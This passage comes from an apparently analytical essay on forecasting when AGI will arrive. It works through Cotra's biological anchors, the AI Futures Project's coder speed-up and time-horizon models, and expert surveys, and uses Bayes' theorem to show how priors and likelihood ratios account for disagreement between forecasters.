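A different error was in the form of Cotra's prior, which gave a distribution for the computing power required but single values for the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. Someone who had thought growth rates of 3.6 and 10.7 equally likely would have considered both 2041 and 2031 serious possibilities for the medium-horizon network. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

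Correcting the inputs moves the result to about 2030, which Astral Codex Ten counts in the method's favour. The calculation uses Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. This is encouraging, but 2030 only matches current opinion. There is no observed date to check it against, so nobody knows yet whether the corrected model is right.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Cotra's revision

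Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. He saw no reason for the brain's computation to determine how much a machine would need, and he expected new ideas that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. *Bio Anchors* reproduces one of his tests. If algorithms improve as slowly as Cotra assumed, the technology of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. This is very hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 were just learning how to train networks with many layers.

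The example may show that Cotra's rate was too low, which turned out to be true. It may instead show that some advances make possible what no affordable amount of computing could do before, in which case no rate is right. Progress since 2020 fits the first conclusion better, because larger training runs have continued to improve AI in fairly predictable ways.

Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods wouldn't produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. AGI could therefore arrive early through either existing methods or new ones. He was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra did, although the new methods he had in mind haven't been needed so far.

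Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of around 2040. Her earlier probabilities had been about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. The update multiplied her odds by 3 for 2036 but by only 1.5 for 2050, so she changed her mind mostly about the near future.

Only part of that change was a response to evidence. Progress in AI had surprised her, and she had become more hopeful about training on short tasks. But she had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", which raises the probability even without new evidence.

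### From brains to trends in coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Its later *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps Cotra's idea of effective computing power but doesn't use the human brain to estimate how much of it AGI needs. *AI Futures Model* argues that trends in what AI can do are now better evidence for that estimate than comparisons with the brain.

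The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It falls short of AGI because it could still be bad at law, teaching or even choosing which experiments to run. The milestone closest to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group dates this milestone by estimating how much faster AI research would go once coding is automated.

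At first the group relied on time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so in August 2026 the group added two other measures. These are the revenue of the leading AI company and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, which the group prefers.

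### Three inputs and a date

AI Futures Project also offers a version of the speed-up method simple enough to work by hand. A programmer with a speed-up of 2× does in one day what used to take two. The gain is the part above 1×, and the method assumes that the gain grows exponentially. The wait for the Automated Coder is then

doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has median estimates of 2× for the present speed-up, 5 months for the doubling time and 20× for the threshold. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

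| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Threshold | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2× | 10 months | 20× | 42 months | March 2030 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 months | September 2028 |

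The wait is proportional to the doubling time but changes slowly with the other two inputs. Halving the present gain adds one doubling, or five months, to the wait. A present speed-up of 1.04× instead of 2× means a gain 25 times smaller, which adds less than two years.

Most of these values come from real sources, whose estimates differ. The 1.04× comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04× to 1.2×. METR thinks its result is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04× as roughly a lower bound. The 4× is the average from an April 2026 survey of staff at Anthropic, who may well overestimate how much their own product helps them. The 32× is the median threshold in the group's full model.

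The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's surveys show the speed-up rising from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The gain over 1× therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The later survey was about an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly because researchers he respects think growth is slower.

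If staff exaggerate every gain by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out of the doubling time. But the two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can put a prior on them. Suppose she gives weights of 25%, 50% and 25% to present speed-ups of 1.2×, 2× and 4×, and the same weights to doubling times of 3.5, 5 and 10 months. With the threshold at 20×, the nine combinations give these waits in months:

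| | 3.5-month doubling (25%) | 5-month doubling (50%) | 10-month doubling (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× (25%) | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 2× (50%) | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4× (25%) | 9 | 13 | 27 |

Only the waits of 42 and 66 months run past the end of 2029. If the inputs are independent, those two cells have a combined weight of 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, which leaves an 81% chance of an Automated Coder before 2030. A forecaster who gave the ten-month doubling time a weight of 60% instead of 25% would get a chance of 1 − 0.60 × 0.75, or 55%, from the same model and the same possible values.

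A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up doesn't show that a company could do without its programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. Work then goes 1 / 0.05 = 20 times as fast, but nothing gets finished without the people. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, because the group finds it unrealistic that people would stay better at some of them forever. This assumption is reasonable for coding, but it is a prior that no measured speed-up can confirm.

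### Exponential or faster

The shape of the growth curve matters much more for time horizons. On an exponential curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. On a faster curve, each doubling takes only a fraction r of the previous one. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

and, if r is below 1, even infinitely many take only D / (1 − r). With a first doubling of 4 months and r = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

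(The group's model measures growth against effective computing power instead of months. The two are equivalent here if the logarithm of effective computing power rises steadily.)

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7 doublings | 14 doublings | 21 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 38 months | 112 months | 256 months |
| The same | 28 months | 56 months | 84 months |
| 1% shorter | 27 months | 53 months | 76 months |
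| 10% shorter | 21 months | 31 months | 36 months |

The last two curves differ by six months if the Automated Coder is 7 doublings away, and by more than three years if it is 21 doublings away. The threshold is crucial for someone who expects exponential growth but matters little to someone who is confident of the fastest curve.

In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explained how he weighs possible growth curves for AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. The group's original model gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Lifland now gives about 90% to faster growth, mainly because he thinks AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. He also thinks that going from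 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

The first argument shows that growth has to become faster than exponential at some point, but not that this will happen soon. It also assumes that AI will one day surpass people at everything, so a forecaster who uses it to estimate whether AGI will arrive is assuming part of the answer. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of ever arriving has less reason than Lifland to assign a 90% probability to the faster curve.

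The data so far barely help settle the matter, though in principle they could. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the fourth takes only 14% less than the first. A drop that small would be easy to miss, since Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell by 27%, from 5.5 months to 4, between December 2025 and April 2026. Time horizons started growing faster around 2024, when companies began letting models work longer on each problem. That could be the start of continuous acceleration, or a single shift from one exponential curve to a steeper one.

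Lifland gives only a little weight to how well a curve fits the past. Raising the faster curve's probability from 45% to 90% by evidence alone would take a likelihood ratio of 11 (the odds rise from 0.82 to 9), and he doesn't claim to have evidence that strong. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get an infinite time horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland accepted that forecasts will depend on intuition until people agree on a trend and how to extend it.

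The choice of curve has less effect with programmers' speed-up because the threshold is only about four doublings away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, Kokotajlo's 21 months become 18. This is a good reason to prefer the method, even though speed-ups are harder to measure than AI systems' time horizons.

### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The group has changed its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*, more because it corrected its model than because of new data. The original version assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, AI software improves twice as fast. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so research has to keep speeding up to maintain the same rate of progress. The December 2025 model, which fixed this and other problems, put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the original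 had.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the dates forward again.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early or mid 2032 | Better model of how AI speeds up AI research |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a lower threshold |
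| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on speed-up and revenue |

(The group's own posts give both early and mid 2032 for Lifland's first median.)

METR had released a new version of its time horizon tests, which showed a faster trend, and newly tested models continued that trend. Lifland lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo lowered his to 4. If the threshold is, say, ten doublings away, Lifland's change alone brings it ten months closer, and Kokotajlo's brings it fifteen months closer.

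Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the threshold by three removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He based this change on his judgment of how much capability the job requires, rather than on the trend.

In August, the methods based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate groups, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple speed-up model before he set his inputs for the full one. All three measures also reflect the same recent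 progress in AI, so a slowdown would make all three dates wrong.

The August forecast was still the latest on the group's list of posts in late November, according to AI Futures Project.

### Adjusting the output by judgement

All three forecasters adjust the model's results before reporting a forecast. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, because he was worried about factors the model leaves out, such as the possibility that AI's reliability will improve more slowly than its technical skill.

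His adjustment is roughly what a hyperprior would produce. Suppose he gave the model 86% weight and gave the other 14% to the hypothesis that no Automated Coder arrives before 2035. The chance of an Automated Coder would then be 60% by 2030 (0.86 × 70%) and 77% by 2035 (0.86 × 90%). Stating the adjustment this way would make it easier to revise, because the weight on the model should rise if its shorter-term forecasts come true.

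In December, Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and later thought that the adjusted date looked more accurate. Kokotajlo stayed closer to the model. In August he moved its date one month earlier, mainly because events were running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

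Lifland and Halstead both treat unknown problems as a reason for later dates. This is often right for projects, because many more things can delay them than speed them up. But Cotra's case is a reason for caution, because she made a similar adjustment for what her data might have missed, and nearly all the errors in her model turned out to have made its dates too late.

### From an Automated Coder to AGI

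An Automated Coder would make it faster to run experiments but not better at choosing them. The model therefore treats research taste, the skill of picking and interpreting experiments, as a separate ability. Whether progress then accelerates without any extra computers depends on two numbers. Every tenfold improvement in AI software multiplies the value of research effort by 10^M, through better taste. The next tenfold improvement requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 10^β. If R is that total, then

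rate of growth of R is proportional to R^(M/β)

If M is greater than β, each doubling of R takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If M is smaller, progress slows until more computing power becomes available.

The group estimates β from the history of AI software, but it has much less evidence for M. It asked people how much better the top researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, then estimated how fast AI will move through that range based on other skills. Nobody has watched AI pass through the whole human range of research taste, so M is largely a prior.

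Halstead adds another prior by hand. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, so in each simulation he caps the wait between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. Regardless of the rest of the model, this guarantees at least a 25% chance that expert-level AI follows within two years, 50% within five and 75% within ten. Disagreement with his AGI forecast may therefore come from these four options rather than from the benchmarks.

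All the August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out government action to slow it down. The group had previously been unclear about this, and its members had been making different assumptions. The probability that the milestone will actually arrive also depends on how likely a slowdown is and how much effect it would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deliberate slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 30%. Halstead's 60% then becomes 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 30%, or 51%.

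## Why experts' estimates differ so widely

Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group and use the same model, but in April 2026 their median dates for an Automated Coder were two years apart. Among AI experts in general, estimates differ by decades. Part of the spread arises because experts answer survey questions about different events, and part because they disagree about AI.

### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

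The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the expert median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying 25% and 75% by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

The 26 years between the quartiles reflect how unsure a typical expert is about her own answer, not how much the experts disagree. The quartiles could be the same whether every expert's median was 2050 or the experts' medians ranged from 2030 to 2090.

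The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), measures the two kinds of spread separately. Across all the panel's questions, uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts each make up roughly half of the total variation. The split uses a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

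The proportions may differ for AGI dates, but if they are also half and half, we can estimate how far apart the experts are. On a bell curve, quartiles 26 years apart correspond to a standard deviation of 26 / 1.35, or about 19 years. The experts' central dates would then also have a standard deviation of 19 years. A quarter would have central dates before about 2037 and a quarter after about 2063, and two experts picked at random would differ by 22 years on average.

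The variances add, so the standard deviation of the whole panel's forecast would be 19 × √2, or 27 years. A reader who adopts one expert's forecast, with its standard deviation of 19 years, is therefore too confident unless she has a good reason to trust that expert over the others.

### How many experts say "never"

An older survey shows how far experts disagreed about whether AGI will *ever* arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report 170 answers collected in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier target than Davidson's AGI. The median answers put the probability of such a machine at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

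Respondents could also tick "never" when asked for the year by which AGI would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely. For the 10% year, 1.2% did so, for the 50% year 4.1%, and for the 90% year 16.5%. Those who ticked "never" for the 90% year put the probability that AGI will ever exist below 90%, but they didn't necessarily think it impossible. If people answered consistently, subtracting each figure from the next gives the share of respondents who put that probability between 10% and 50%, and between 50% and 90%.

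| Probability that such a machine will ever exist | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 83.5% |
| 50% to 90% | 12.4% |
| 10% to 50% | 2.9% |
| Below 10% | 1.2% |

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so these figures leave out the risk of wars and other catastrophes. On that assumption, few respondents doubted that artificial general intelligence would eventually be built.

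They disagreed far more about the date. The standard deviation of the 50% dates was 153 years, although a few very late answers raised it a lot. The mean was 2081, while the median was 2040. With about 160 dated answers, one respondent choosing 3000 instead of 2040 would move the mean by six years.

Some of the answers were also careless. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But only two people ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the machine would have a 10% chance of existing. So most of the 30 apparently gave a year for it, which contradicts their earlier answer.

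### The wording of the question

Müller and Bostrom also report results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the original workshop. Of 123 people, 41% said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. On the same day, 14% of 110 people said that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The share of "never" answers was about three times as high for the first question as for the second, though the questions aren't equivalent, since a simulation of thought might leave out some aspects of intelligence.

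The largest known effect of this kind comes from the newest big survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

The survey told people answering either question to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues' point that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability therefore doesn't justify a later date. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. This makes most of the 69-year gap hard to justify. Perhaps people think of short, well-defined pieces of work when they read "task", and of a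 surgeon's or a plumber's whole working life when they read "occupation".

Even with the definition fixed, the framing of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, a survey can name a probability and ask for the year, as Müller and Bostrom did, or name a year and ask for the probability. A person with a settled timeline would give matching answers to both, but many people probably don't have one until asked, and the question then influences their answer.

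The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its 2026 results gives two definitions. The main text uses the panel's usual standard of a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's human benchmark is harder to beat, and anyone comparing the forecast of 2050 with another has to choose between the two definitions.

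### A question about the panel itself

An earlier question to the same panel shows how wording can confuse even the people who write the survey. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. It then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these are different quantities.

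Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The best answer is 36% because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because rapid progress is the less likely outcome. So an expert who believes 23% could correctly answer 36% or 20%, depending on a scoring rule she probably wasn't thinking about. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread the question.

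The institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended asking the question this way by arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas anyone can count votes in 2030. It also said that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the criticism applied to one question out of 18 and didn't invalidate the rest, but would have asked for the expert's own probability as well. Asking for both would have been better, because readers would have learned what the experts themselves believed and the institute could still have scored the forecasts.

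The 2026 question about AGI is less vulnerable because experts answer it with a probability. But the answer also depends on the panel's future vote, so an expert must allow for the panel being wrong. If she thinks a majority would recognise AGI 95% of the time, and would declare it by mistake 5% of the time, her answer of 80% implies that her probability of AGI itself is (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 83%. The effect on the date could be larger. If the panel would argue for five years before a majority agreed, a forecast of 2050 for the vote implies AGI in 2045.

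### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Surveys also differ in whom they ask. Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from four groups.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for 50% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 166 years |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 144 years |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 200 years |
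| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 110 years |

Attendees of a conference on AGI gave the earliest dates and were the most willing to reply. They supplied 42% of the answers, which helps explain why the overall median was 2040 when the medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. But the group medians were all within ten years of each other, while the standard deviation within every group was over a century, so knowing a person's group would have been little help in guessing their date.

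The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which reports on a newer panel, likewise finds no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy experts. It also finds few differences between experts and superforecasters, although superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI in a 2022 tournament. The public differs from both groups on some questions. Asked when AI will achieve 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

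Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. They know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they also need investors and staff, who like to hear that AGI is close. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much this motive weakens their predictions as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive would predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if it were that close, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a prior probability of 20% to 27%. If a disinterested expert would make the same prediction 60% of the time if AGI were that close, and 15% of the time if it weren't, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

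Motives other than money can also affect experts' estimates. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Lambert (2026) argues that the culture of the leading labs and of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted. If he is right, agreement among a thousand lab employees is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements, because the employees hear the same rumours and talk mostly to each other.

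The recent record, however, is a good argument against dismissing the insiders. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. A reader who ignored them because of their incentives would have done worse than one who allowed for some delay. This record covers only short-term progress, though, and the same leaders' forecasts of AGI could be off by decades rather than a year.

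### Colleagues who disagree

Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same definition and have the same information. People with similar training, in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sarma and colleagues group the disputes into three questions: whether current approaches can be scaled up to AGI, how fast capabilities would grow, and how quickly society would change as a result. They don't estimate how much disagreement would remain if everyone adopted one definition.

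Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI at the time, gave different estimates on its podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Erdil had co-written, with Sevilla, the version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on the length of a trial. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected transformative AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15.

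These colleagues had access to the same research on computing power and algorithms. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret AI's uneven abilities, and in particular about whether acting as an independent agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Someone who thinks it is will give a brilliant AI result in mathematics a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the result is almost as probable if capable agents are 30 years away as if they are close. Someone who thinks all these abilities improve together will give it a much higher ratio.

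### Splitting a gap into prior and likelihood ratio

When two people share a definition and the evidence, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic, any remaining gap must come from their priors, their likelihood ratios or both. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the two causes separate exactly:

ratio of posterior odds = ratio of prior odds × ratio of likelihood ratios

Two invented forecasters, Ines and Karl, estimate the probability of AGI by 2036, assuming that it has not arrived by the end of 2026. Both treat each calendar year as a trial and use one virtual success. Ines compares AGI with the successful technologies on Davidson's list and chooses a first-trial probability of 1/50, which gives her a prior of 7.8%. Karl thinks AGI is much more ambitious than those projects, so he chooses 1/1000 and gets 0.93%.

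They then consider AI's progress since 2020. Ines thinks this progress was 20 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, and Karl thinks 5 times. Their posteriors are in opposite corners of this table.

| | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 4.5% (Karl) | 16% |
| First-trial probability of 1/50 | 30% | 63% (Ines) |

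Ines's posterior odds are 36 times Karl's because her prior odds were 9 times his and her likelihood ratio was 4 times his. On a logarithmic scale, their different choices of reference class account for 61% of the gap (ln 9 / ln 36 ≈ 0.61), and their different readings of the evidence account for the other 39%.

Percentage points would be a misleading measure of how much the prior and the likelihood ratio each contribute to the gap, because the result depends on which one Karl changes first. If he adopts Ines's prior first, his estimate rises by 25 points, and adopting her likelihood ratio then adds another 33. If he adopts her likelihood ratio first, it adds 11 points and her prior then adds 47. In either order, each change multiplies his odds by the same factor.

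The table also shows that Karl could accept everything Ines says about recent progress and still estimate the probability of AGI at 16%. To raise his estimate above 50%, she would have to persuade him that AGI belongs in the same category as antibiotics and the Moon landing, and no fact about language models will do that directly.

Many forecasters have a base rate and a detailed model that give very different answers, and they settle on something in between instead of multiplying a prior by a likelihood ratio. For example, counting years with Davidson's central choices gives a base rate, as of the end of 2026, of a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, while a trend model might give 80% (an invented figure).

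| Weight on the trend model | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 72% |

Three people could therefore agree on every number in both methods and still report 10%, 41% and 72%. The weight reflects how much a person trusts detailed models of new technologies, which depends partly on how well she thinks such models have performed in other fields. Forecasters rarely publish it. Halstead, for example, lowered his model's figures without stating a weight.

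The panel's superforecasters give a median date for AGI three years earlier than the experts', although their habit of using base rates might be expected to produce later dates. But a forecaster who uses the average time taken by ambitious inventions will get a later date than one who uses the rate at which AI systems have beaten benchmarks since 2023.

### One report, several readings

In autumn 2026, many forecasters had to interpret the same new report from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

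Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a 10 November post that replaced their August forecasts. (This is consistent with attributing 80% of a twofold acceleration to AI on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) In August, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

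They changed their forecasts a lot in response. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

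Two people can update by very different amounts on the same report and both be right, given the evidence each had already counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter timelines are the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace of development. On this view, METR's report had a modest likelihood ratio because it confirmed what he already believed. It was much stronger evidence for someone who had discounted the companies' statements as marketing, because it came from an outside evaluator.

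Forecasters can also interpret the report differently. If Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the historical rate instead of 2, and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI multiplies progress by only 1.2. If the pace is 3 times the historical rate, AI multiplies progress by 2.4. A forecaster who accepts METR's full range can therefore conclude either that AI is a useful research tool or that an explosive acceleration has begun.

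The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly similar kind of AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give 35% to 65% for a date more than a decade earlier. New evidence may explain some of the difference, because the panel answered in the spring. The panel also had to allow for deliberate slowdowns, commercial release and its own members' reluctance to agree. Together, these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

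Christiano, who criticised the ten-step estimate of 0.4%, also has one of the shorter timelines. In November he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Such AI would be well beyond AGI, so his chance of AGI within a year must be at least as high. Mowshowitz lists several other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point at which people can no longer change the outcome and the point at which AI is visibly in charge. Two forecasts a few years apart may agree completely if they refer to different events.

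### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A conversation at the end of November lets us trace one disagreement to its source. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary, they mainly disagree about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, with Kokotajlo above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's own figure in the interview is 10% to 20% over the next three years.

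Erdil attributes the disagreement to differing views on a "software-only singularity", the idea that better AI could use a fixed supply of computing power and data much more efficiently to improve AI research, producing still better AI in a loop that continues for a long time. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the existing evidence isn't enough for high confidence in such a loop. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

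The probability of the explosion is the chance that AI research is automated in time multiplied by the chance that this automation leads to a large acceleration. With invented numbers, Kokotajlo might give automation a 75% chance and acceleration 70%, which makes the explosion 53% likely. If Erdil agreed about automation but gave acceleration a 27% chance, he would get 20%. He would also get about 20% if he gave automation a 29% chance and agreed with Kokotajlo about acceleration. His own explanation suggests that he doubts the acceleration, but his median date for full automation is 2040, so he may well have lower numbers for both factors.

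The odds at 50% are 4 times the odds at 20% and 9 times the odds at 10%. Different priors could explain the entire factor of 4. If Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, Kokotajlo started at 20% and Erdil at 6%. Different assessments of the evidence could also explain all of it. If both started at 11%, Kokotajlo's likelihood ratio is 8 and Erdil's is 2. Erdil's remark that the evidence is insufficient fits either explanation, because how much evidence is sufficient depends on the prior.

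Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much more than Patel had expected, and they don't consider the difference in their probabilities huge. Their dates make it look bigger, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Those dates are for different events, but a similar gap can arise even for the same event. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028, and otherwise expects steady progress to add 2.5 percentage points a year, reaches 50% only at the end of 2040. If they gave the explosion a 51% chance instead, they would pass 50% by the end of 2028.

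In the AI Futures Project's model, the dispute is mainly about whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of discoveries, and there is little evidence about research taste. METR's report helps only a little, because a company can be working at twice its old pace whether the feedback loop is about to accelerate or about to run out. Kokotajlo and Erdil therefore both have to rely largely on their priors for the quantity they disagree about most.

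## Whether new evidence brings different priors together

Kokotajlo and Erdil will see much of the same evidence over the next few years. If they assign the same likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence, the ratio between their odds will not change, although their estimates may well move closer in percentage points.

### The constant gap in odds

Call two people's prior odds O₁ and O₂. If both give a piece of evidence the likelihood ratio L, their posterior odds are O₁ × L and O₂ × L, and

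(O₁ × L) / (O₂ × L) = O₁ / O₂

L cancels. It cancels again for the next piece of evidence, and for every one after that.

Suppose a sceptic assigns a prior of 1% to AGI arriving by some date, and a believer assigns 50%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so the believer's odds are 99 times the sceptic's. The ratio is the same in every row of this table.

| Combined likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Believer | Gap in percentage points |
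|---|---|---|---|
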